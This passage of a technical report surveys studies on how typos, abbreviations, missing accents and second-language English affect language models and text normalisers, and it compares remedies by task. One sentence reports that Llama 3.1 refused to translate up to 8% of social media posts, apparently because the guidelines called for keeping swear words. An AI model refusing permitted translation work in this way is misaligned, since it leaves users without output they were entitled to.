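Two other recent studies compare typing errors with forms that people often choose, and their results differ from those of the bias test. The first, Zafar and Nowaczyk's *Mind the Gap* (September 2026), examines programs that find personal data so that an organisation can remove it. It is unrelated to the 2025 paper of the same name about messages to chat assistants. Zafar and Nowaczyk tested spaCy, a free language-processing tool; Presidio, which combines spaCy with fixed patterns for items such as card numbers; and Qwen2.5-3B, a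 small language model.

The researchers filled ten sentence templates with invented names, addresses and numbers to make 100 clean examples. For each of seven kinds of informal or irregular text, they filled eight templates in the same way to make 80 examples. The table gives F1 scores for four sets of examples.

| System | Clean | Conversational | Typing errors | No punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
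| spaCy | 75.5 | 77.0 | 52.2 | 68.3 |
| Presidio | 81.8 | 76.9 | 65.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.1 | 83.3 | 86.9 | 87.3 |

Typing errors hurt spaCy and Presidio far more than conversational style did, but Qwen did worse on conversational style. It returned an empty list for one message that began "lmao yeah so" and contained a person's name and email address. Qwen's training text probably included many misspelled words, whereas spaCy depends more on familiar word forms and Presidio's patterns depend more on exact formats.

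Another set used abbreviated labels, such as "nm" for "name" and "ph" for "phone". Qwen scored highest here too, but its lead was smaller than on typing errors. Both other systems scored higher on abbreviations than on typing errors.

These comparisons are rough because the clean and informal examples are different sentences. That may be why spaCy scored slightly higher on conversational text than on clean text. The rows also aren't directly comparable with each other, because Zafar and Nowaczyk scored spaCy only on names of people and places but scored the others on many more kinds of data.

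In the second study, *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used paired questions to test three changes to French text: missing apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), missing accents ("ecole" for "école") and typos from hitting a neighbouring key. They took 4,200 multiple-choice questions from seven existing collections, on tasks ranging from mathematics to review ratings, and made a lightly and a more heavily altered version of each. They set some questions aside to adjust the models' probabilities, which left 1,120 test questions for each kind of change.

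The next table shows the average change in accuracy across the seven tasks, in percentage points, for the more heavily altered versions.

| Model | Apostrophes left out (5% of words) | Accents left out (10% of words) | Neighbouring keys (10% of words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.7 | −0.6 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.7 | −0.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |
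| Gemma-3-12B | +0.2 | −0.9 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.7 | −0.1 | −1.1 |

A change of 0.7 points is only eight questions, so the small differences between models in the first two columns mean little. In the smaller models, typing errors clearly did more harm than missing accents, although both affected the same share of words. The apostrophe results are harder to compare because the researchers changed half as many words in that test.

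Missing accents may have a larger effect in practice than Yu and colleagues measured. To keep the original answers valid, they left the accents on certain ambiguous words, such as "où" (where), which becomes "ou" (or) without its accent. This excludes some of the cases most likely to cause misunderstandings.

Across these results, chosen forms are not consistently easier or harder than accidental ones. "Jai" keeps every letter of "j'ai", while "tix" drops most of "tickets". This is another reason to report results for each form separately.

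### More answers change than accuracy suggests

In the French study, as in the worked paired test, many answers changed even though accuracy fell only slightly. On the more heavily altered questions, Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell by 1.3 points, but 11.5% of its answers changed. Of all its answers, 5.3% went from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right. The remaining changes were from one wrong answer to another. The other five models changed between 4.5% and 6.7% of their answers.

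Most of the harmful changes occurred where the model's first and second choices had been close in probability. Yu and colleagues sorted each model's originally correct answers by this gap. The quarter with the smallest gaps contained 63% of the harmful changes for Gemma-3-4B and between 83% and 94% for the other models. A team that can see these probabilities could therefore look for the answers most vulnerable to noise among those with small gaps.

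Noise also made the models' probabilities less reliable. The researchers measured this with negative log-likelihood, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. It rises when a model becomes less confident in the right answer, even if its choice stays the same. Qwen3-32B lost less accuracy than Qwen3-14B (0.7 points against 1.3), but its average negative log-likelihood rose more (0.024 against 0.018). A system that uses a model's confidence to decide when to ask a person for help could thus get worse even if its accuracy hardly changes.

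### Typing errors combined with second-language English

People who write in a second language also make typing errors, so one message may contain both unusual grammar and misspelled words. In April 2026, Liu, Yang and colleagues tested the two separately and together in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*. They used a program to rewrite standard English prompts as beginners with eight different first languages might write them. They then added typing errors at rates of 10%, 40% and 70% with MULTYPO, the keyboard-based program described earlier.

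The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. The last two columns average the results for the eight languages.

| Model | Clean | 10% typing errors | 70% typing errors | Second-language English | Second-language English with 70% typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 80.8 | 70.4 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 62.7 |
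| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 68.6 | 62.6 | 56.4 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2 | 58.7 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 42.2 |

Rewriting questions in beginner-level second-language English lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 15.3 points, about three times as much as the heaviest typing errors did. This may exaggerate the effect of second-language English, because putting a technical question into a beginner's vocabulary can remove information needed to answer it, and because most people who use English at work write better than beginners.

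To test whether the two problems make each other worse, Liu and colleagues calculated an interaction:

δ = (loss from second-language English + loss from typing errors) − loss from both together

The value is 0 when the combined loss equals the sum of the separate losses, positive when it is smaller, and negative when it is larger. For GPT-5.2 at the 70% rate, the value is (15.3 + 4.9) − 19.7, or about 0.5 points.

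The researchers report an average of 0.108 for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, or about 11 points, but their own accuracy figures give less than 1 point in either direction at every error rate. Their values for the other three models match the accuracy figures. Only Llama shows a large interaction, and its clean score may be wrong. That score is identical to Qwen's, and Llama apparently lost 10.5 points from 10% typing errors in standard English but only about 1 point from the same rate in second-language English. If the true clean score is lower, much of the interaction disappears. The two losses on MMLU are therefore mostly additive.

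The average interaction was also close to zero for mathematics problems. In MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations, the combined loss was larger than the sum of the separate losses for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek but smaller for Qwen. GPT-4o scored these answers, and the researchers don't say whether it saw the clean or the noisy prompts. If it saw the noisy ones, they may also have affected its scores.

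The pattern was different in the bias test, where the four judges fabricated bias more often with three kinds of noise together (530 times) than with informal spelling (433), typing errors (413) or missing punctuation (197) alone. The combined count was only about half the sum of the separate counts (1,043), although the researchers describe the effect as compounding. At full intensity, Qwen3 fabricated 2.5 times as many verdicts with combined noise as with typing errors alone.

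Testing one kind of noise can therefore understate the loss on messages that contain several, but adding up separate results may overstate it. Testing on the realistic combinations described earlier avoids both problems, but few of these studies did so. The French study tested each change separately, and the 2021 dialogue study used a mixture only for training.

### Stronger models and different tasks

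Stronger models were usually less affected by noise, but size doesn't fully explain this. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are about the same size, yet informal spelling changed more than twice as many of Llama's verdicts as Qwen's. In the French test, larger models within each family lost less accuracy from typing errors. The smallest Qwen3 model lost 4.0 points and the largest lost 0.9. Losses from missing apostrophes didn't follow this trend, perhaps because they were already so small.

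Noise can still lower a strong model's scores substantially on some tasks. Liu and colleagues used IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows precise instructions, and AlpacaFarm, in which GPT-4o compares an answer with an example. At a 70% error rate, GPT-5.2 lost 25.5 percentage points on IFEval, 4.9 on MMLU and less than 1 on AlpacaFarm. Qwen2.5-7B lost only 13.3 points on IFEval, but GPT-5.2 still scored higher.

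Part of the IFEval loss may come from how the test works. Its instructions can require particular words in the answer. If a typo changes one of those words in the prompt, a model that copies the typo will fail, because the checking program still looks for the original word. Users can cause a similar problem in real use when they mistype a file name or product code.

In general knowledge questions, a model can often recover a noisy word from the rest of the question, and the answer options limit the possible meanings. Noise does more harm in tasks that depend on exact characters, such as the coding requests in which emoticons changed commands. Moderation can also depend on a single word, and disguising one word per comment lowered detection in NoisyHate.

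Only the bias test used the newest models in these studies, GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and Gemma-4-12B (June 2026). The second-language results cover GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two smaller models, and the French results cover Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The detailed figures for abbreviations in dialogue requests are for a BERT model from 2021. None of the five studies tested leetspeak, so their results give no estimate of its effect.

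## Choosing a remedy: correct the text, train on noise or change the model

A team whose system fails on noisy messages can correct the text before the system processes it, train the system on noisy text, or switch to a different kind of model. Correcting the text is usually the quickest to try because it doesn't require changing the system. But every message, including those that need no correction, must then pass through another program that makes its own mistakes.

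### MoNoise: ranking candidates from several sources

MoNoise, the program that van der Goot and colleagues tested with their fourteen categories, works on tweets in four steps:

1. It collects candidates for every word from Aspell (a free spelling checker), from a set of vectors that places words with similar uses close together, and from a list of replacements in the training data.
2. It adds the original word to the candidates, so that it can decide to change nothing.
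3. It gives each candidate a set of numbers, including how likely the candidate is next to the surrounding words in edited text and in tweets.
4. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, ranks the candidates. The program outputs the top one.

The researchers split the LexNorm2015 training tweets into ten parts and tested MoNoise on each part after training it on the other nine. The results varied widely by category:

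| Result | Categories |
|---|---|
| Almost completely solved | Missing apostrophes ("im"), regular transformations ("foolin") |
| Hardest of those it attempts | Typographical errors ("throwg"), phonetic transformations ("rizky"), merges ("alot") |
| Not handled at all | Splits ("screen shot"), unknown |

Typographical errors and phonetic transformations often involve only a letter or two, so the researchers were surprised that they were among the hardest to correct. MoNoise often left typographical errors unchanged because it ranked the original word first. When the researchers specified which words needed correcting, it did much better in almost every category. Phrasal abbreviations did not improve, because MoNoise can expand "lol" only if the expansion is in its list.

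MoNoise also changed 198 words that were already correct. That is only about 0.5% of the correct words in those tweets, but the damage depends on how much noise there is to fix. NLP-progress' *Lexical Normalization*, a page that tracks published results, gives MoNoise a recall of 80.3% on the LexNorm2015 test tweets. Suppose both rates stay the same on other text:

| Share of words that are noisy | Noisy words fixed per 10,000 words | Correct words damaged per 10,000 words |
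|---|---|---|
| 9%, as in LexNorm2015 | 722 | 45 |
| 1% | 80 | 48 |
| 0.5% | 40 | 49 |

On fairly clean text, the program would damage more words than it fixed. The damage might be smaller in practice, since formal messages contain fewer odd-looking words, but a team should measure the noise rate in its data before installing a corrector.

### FiRo: choosing from a small cluster

Nguyen and Chen designed FiRo to correct misspellings while changing clean text as little as possible. It also has four steps:

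1. It builds a vector for each word from the vectors of its characters. It joins the vector of the first letter, the average for the middle letters, and the vector of the last letter. Swapping middle letters doesn't change the average, so "tomorrow" and "tomrorow" get the same vector.
2. It mixes in the two neighbouring words. If hᵢ is the vector of word i, the new vector is αhᵢ + 0.5(1 − α)(hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ₊₁). FiRo learns α in training. If α were 0.6, the word itself would contribute 60% and each neighbour 20%. A misspelling can't affect words further away.
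3. It finds the word's cluster, which contains every word within one edit of it from a list of 100,000 common English words. Clusters have fewer than 100 words.
4. It compares the mixed vector with the vector of each word in the cluster and outputs the best match.

To test FiRo, the researchers made ten increasingly noisy copies of each clean sentence and ran the program on them. They then calculated two scores from the set of outputs, Z:

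Robustness = (|Z| + 1 − |uniq(Z)|) / |Z|

Fidelity = the average share of words in each output that match the clean sentence

Here |Z| is the number of outputs and |uniq(Z)| is the number of different ones. If eleven outputs include three different sentences, robustness is (11 + 1 − 3) / 11, or 0.82. A program that always produced the same sentence would score 1 for robustness even if the sentence was useless, so the two scores should be read together.

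FiRo scored 0.962 for robustness and 0.910 for fidelity, so about one word in eleven still differed from the clean sentence. An earlier method, Robust Encoding, scored 0.931 for robustness and 0.678 for fidelity. It replaces each group of similar words with one representative, regardless of context. In one example, it turned the "host" of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* into its "heart" and "Los Angeles" into "less angeles".

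FiRo can't handle many of the forms in this report because its clusters are limited to one edit. One edit can turn "b4" into "be", "by" or "b", but "before" is five edits away, so it is never in the cluster. FiRo will choose the wrong word or leave "b4" unchanged, however clear the context. Allowing five edits would not help much, because the cluster would then include every word of up to five letters, and thousands of these look nothing like "b4". FiRo could still correct "b4d" to "bad", which takes one edit.

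Nguyen and Chen acknowledge that the program would need larger clusters for "b4" and "gr8". Clusters based on sound or on a list of known abbreviations could include "before" without including every short word, but Nguyen and Chen did not test this.

The two scores also come from the single-word synthetic noise described earlier, which suits FiRo's design. The researchers also tested FiRo on human errors, using corrections from public code projects on GitHub. They kept only English samples that had a high probability of being typos and whose sentences were easy for a language model to predict. On the remaining 53,154 samples, FiRo had a precision of 51.4% and a recall of 46.3%, compared with 30.6% and 29.8% for the better of two older correctors. About half of FiRo's changes were still wrong, and it missed more than half the errors, even though the filter had removed other kinds of noise.

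### Language models as correctors

MoNoise and FiRo are now mainly of historical interest, because a large language model can suggest words that no list or cluster contains. In the 2026 comparison described earlier, Buaphet and colleagues combined language models with older methods:

1. A smaller model, XLM-R, marks the words that need replacing.
2. A lookup table replaces a marked word if the training data nearly always gives the same replacement.
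3. A large language model receives each remaining word, marked in its sentence, together with eight examples from the training data.

Marking the words first saves money because most words need no change. In a test covering 17 languages and language mixtures, it reduced the text sent to the language model from 77.8 million tokens to 3.7 million. At GPT-4o's prices in September 2025, the whole test cost about $9.30. Without marking, the input alone would have cost about $195.

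It also limits what the system can correct, since the language model can't fix a word that XLM-R misses. If every marked word had received the right replacement, the average error reduction would have been 85.6, but GPT-4o achieved 53.5. Missed words therefore account for about 14 of the lost points and wrong replacements for about 32. A stronger language model could recover some of those 32 points but none of the 14.

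A model trained for one narrow kind of text may do much better. *MaintNorm* (2024) reports an error reduction of 95.8% on short industrial maintenance notes, using 12,000 examples. The figure isn't directly comparable, because the texts and annotation rules differ and the model also learned to mask sensitive details. But maintenance workers probably use a limited set of abbreviations, so a company with similar notes may find it worthwhile to label a few thousand.

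### RoLASER: training on noisy and clean pairs

A developer can train a model to give noisy and clean sentences the same representation instead of changing the text. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024) did this in *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content* with LASER, a model that turns a sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should get similar vectors, so a search program can find a sentence that shares no words with the query.

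The researchers trained a new model, RoLASER, to imitate LASER in four steps:

1. They took two million English sentences from the web and had a program alter them with a random choice of twelve rules. The rules add abbreviations, slang, leetspeak, keyboard slips and other noise.
2. LASER, the teacher, turned each clean sentence into a vector, t.
3. RoLASER, the student, turned the altered version into a vector, s.
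4. Training adjusted RoLASER to reduce the sum of the squared differences, Σ(tᵢ − sᵢ)².

If the teacher, LASER, receives "see you tomorrow" and the student, RoLASER, receives "c u 2moro", the student learns to produce LASER's vector for the clean sentence. The program left about 28% of the sentences unaltered, so RoLASER also learned to match LASER's output on clean text. Training took 86 hours on eight graphics processors.

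The researchers tested the models by giving them noisy sentences and having a program search all the clean sentences for each one's clean version. The table shows how often the program picked the wrong sentence.

| Noisy sentences | LASER | RoLASER |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Reddit posts | 4.06% | 2.34% |
| Artificial leetspeak | 68.60% | 3.03% |
| Artificial keyboard slips | 19.60% | 7.09% |
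| Artificial social media abbreviations | 15.81% | 1.58% |
| Artificial mixture of noise | 13.17% | 1.22% |

The artificial tests were harder because the clean sentences included near-copies with a changed name, number or meaning, but easier because the noise came from the same rules as the training noise. The 22-fold improvement on leetspeak therefore shows that RoLASER learned the program's substitutions, but not that it can handle any leetspeak a person might type.

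The tests on real posts are more informative, but the gains are smaller. Nishimwe and colleagues describe the improvement on tweets as twofold, but errors only fell from two to one among 1,967 sentences. The Reddit result is firmer, with errors falling from 78 to 45 among 1,922 sentences. RoLASER also had a lower error rate when matching the noisy English posts to their German translations, down from 5.83% to 4.58%. With clean English, the error rate rose from 0.57% to 0.83%.

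The benefit was modest on other tasks. Accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets rose from 50.64% to 51.96%, and the score for comparing ordinary sentences fell from 69.77 to 69.61. In the dialogue systems described earlier, training on noise recovered much more, but most of that gain came from all-capitals text.

RoLASER can only learn the noise its developers thought to include. None of the twelve rules repeats letters or adds emoticons, and the model converts all text to lowercase, which removes any emphasis conveyed by capitals. Nishimwe and colleagues point out that "smh" can mean "shaking my head" or "so much hate", and their method would push the two meanings toward similar vectors. They suggest using the surrounding sentences to tell the meanings apart.

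### Changing how the model reads text

The researchers also trained a version of RoLASER that builds each word's vector from its characters. It chose the wrong Reddit post 3.80% of the time, against 2.34% for the ordinary version, although it might seem better suited to odd spellings. On the artificial mixture, its error rate was 15.74%, higher than LASER's.

It reduced errors on leetspeak from LASER's 68.60% to 12.56%. Its main weakness was that the vectors for the noisy and clean versions of a sentence, though close to each other, were both too far from the vector LASER gave the clean sentence. The researchers think longer and better training could help, although this version had already trained for 170 hours.

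Models that read bytes gave similarly mixed results on noisy text in the tokenisation tests. Changing the model also takes the most work for most teams, since they would have to repeat all their other tests. It makes sense when a team is choosing a new model anyway.

### Should a system normalise at all?

The case for normalisation began with tools that were trained on newspapers and did worse on tweets. In results that Eisenstein collected, a part-of-speech tagger's accuracy fell from 97% on newspaper text to 85% on tweets, and the F1 score of a program that finds names fell from 86% to 44%. Four parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, lost at least ten points each.

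Correcting the text seems sensible if the tools expect standard text. Buaphet and colleagues cite studies in which normalisation improved tagging, parsing, name finding, sentiment analysis and translation. Eisenstein's figures show how much worse the tools performed on tweets, but they don't measure how much of that loss normalisation recovers. Some of the loss comes from unfamiliar names, topics and grammar, which correcting individual words does not change.

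Normalisation doesn't always help, even when the corrections look good. van der Goot compared manual and automatic normalisation before parsing and concluded that automatic systems could still improve. He also found that small differences in annotation matter, so a normaliser trained on one set of rules may not suit a parser designed for another.

Maarouf and Tanguy (2025), in *Automatic normalization of noisy technical reports with an LLM*, had language models clean up reports of technical faults without changing the structure or the specialist terms. Some combinations of model and prompt achieved a low character error rate, which is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the correct text, divided by that text's length. But a program that labelled parts of the reports did slightly worse on the cleaned text. A team should therefore measure performance on the final task with and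 without the corrector, as well as the quality of the corrections.

The case against normalisation is that it removes meaning. Eisenstein's example is a tweet by the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, "dats why pluto is pluto it can neva b a star". O'Neal can presumably write "that's why Pluto is Pluto", but Eisenstein argues that this would sound like a lecture. This difference in tone might not matter for a program that analyses public opinion, but it does for one that replies to O'Neal or imitates his style.

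Expanding abbreviations can also change the literal meaning. Another of Eisenstein's examples is "yea she dnt like me lol", where "lol" works like an emoticon and makes the complaint less serious. Full expansion gives "yeah she doesn't like me laughing out loud", which seems to mean that she dislikes the writer's laugh. Some abbreviations can be expanded without this problem. In "smh at your ignorance", the abbreviation is part of the sentence's grammar, and "shaking my head at your ignorance" preserves the meaning.

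Eisenstein doesn't reject research on normalisation, and he also criticises the main alternative, adapting tools to social media. Twitter contains both gamers' jokes and official announcements from the British monarchy, so a tool adapted to Twitter as a whole may suit neither. This is a reason to train on messages from the service where the tool will run.

The objections are strongest when the corrected text replaces the original. If a system keeps both, the next program can use the standard spelling to find the topic and the original to judge the tone. This takes more processing, and developers must decide what happens when the two versions lead to different answers. Normalisation is also likely to help current language models less, since they were trained on far more informal writing than the tools Eisenstein described.

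### What translators do with noise

Translators have to decide what to do with every noisy word, and the instructions they are given differ widely. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares the guidelines for four collections of translated social media posts. In the table, "equivalent" means that the translator should use a similar non-standard form in the other language, such as French "mdr" for "lol".

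| Form | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | Standard form | Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Unusual capitals | Standard form | Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Informal abbreviations ("gonna", "u") | Standard form | Standard form | Standard form | Equivalent |
| Informal acronyms ("LOL", "TBH") | Expand if natural | Expand if natural | Equivalent | Equivalent |
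| Emoticons and emoji | Copy | Copy | Copy | Copy |

The purpose of each collection explains some of the differences. FooTweets, a set of posts about the 2014 football World Cup, was built to study sentiment, so it keeps the informal tone. Even in RoCS-MT, which standardises the most, translators may leave "LOL" as it is because people rarely say the full phrase.

The researchers then put these guidelines into the prompts of three language models and compared the output with the human translations. They mainly used COMET, which estimates how close two translations are in meaning, and treated differences of less than 0.5 points as negligible. Only Gemma-2-9B responded well enough for a detailed analysis. Tower, a model trained for translation, largely did not follow the guidelines. Llama 3.1 refused to translate up to 8% of the posts, probably because the guidelines called for keeping swear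 words.

Gemma usually scored best when given a collection's own guidelines or similar ones. On RoCS-MT, the matching guidelines added only 0.21 points, because Gemma already standardised most text without instructions. The other three sets lowered its score there. On MMTC, guidelines raised its score by up to about 9 points, but mostly because Gemma stopped leaving out usernames at the beginning of posts.

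Instructions to preserve noise can also introduce mistakes. Gemma translated one French post as "my life is sad rn now", although "rn" already means "right now". The instructions also didn't help it translate unfamiliar forms. It translated "stoplé", a phonetic spelling of the French for "please", as "stopped" with and without the instructions.

### Choosing by task

The table gives a recommendation for each combination of task and remedy. "Evidence" means a study tested something close to the recommendation. "Judgement" means the recommendation follows from how the remedy works or from related results, but no study described here tested it directly.

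| Task | Keep the original | Add a normalised copy | Retrain on noise | Ask the user to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Yes, with instructions about style (evidence) | Only if the system can't follow such instructions (judgement) | Only if the other remedies fail (judgement) | If a doubtful word changes a fact, such as a dose (judgement) |
| Moderation | Yes (judgement) | Yes, and check both versions (judgement) | Yes, using disguised words the system has missed (judgement) | No (judgement) |
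| Search | Yes, for names and product codes (judgement) | Yes, for keyword search (judgement) | Yes, for search by meaning (evidence) | Offer the corrected query as an option (judgement) |
| Commands to an agent | Yes, exactly as typed (judgement) | Only to help interpret the request (judgement) | Not as the main protection (judgement) | Yes, before any action that is hard to undo (judgement) |

Only two of the sixteen entries are based on evidence, and that evidence is limited. For translation, the evidence comes mainly from one model released in 2024. For search, RoLASER's results show that training helps match noisy posts to clean versions of the same posts, which is easier than finding a useful document for a short query.

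A moderation system can check both the original message and a corrected copy, because correction may reveal a hidden word but removes the evidence that it was disguised. NoisyHate measured how many disguised words the correctors restored but did not report whether this improved detection. Checking both versions will probably catch more abuse and cause more false alarms, so a team should also test this approach on harmless messages.

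A search engine can look for both "gr8 deals" and "great deals" and combine the results. If it searched only for the corrected version, it could miss a shop named "Gr8 Deals". Showing the corrected query as a link lets the user choose without answering a question first.

Correcting text needs the most caution with agents, because a corrector can change a file name. If a user writes "pls del notes4u.txt", the file name might become "notes for you.txt" in the normalised copy, which could be a different file. The agent can use the copy to understand "pls del", but it should take file names, addresses and commands from the original.

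Having the agent ask for confirmation is probably safer than warning the model about emoticons, since the warning barely helped in the tests described earlier. A useful question would state the exact effect, such as "Delete the folder tmp and the 14 files in it?", because a general "Are you sure?" would not reveal that the agent had misread a tilde as the home directory. Agents should probably ask only about actions that are hard to undo, since people who see too many questions may start to approve them without reading.
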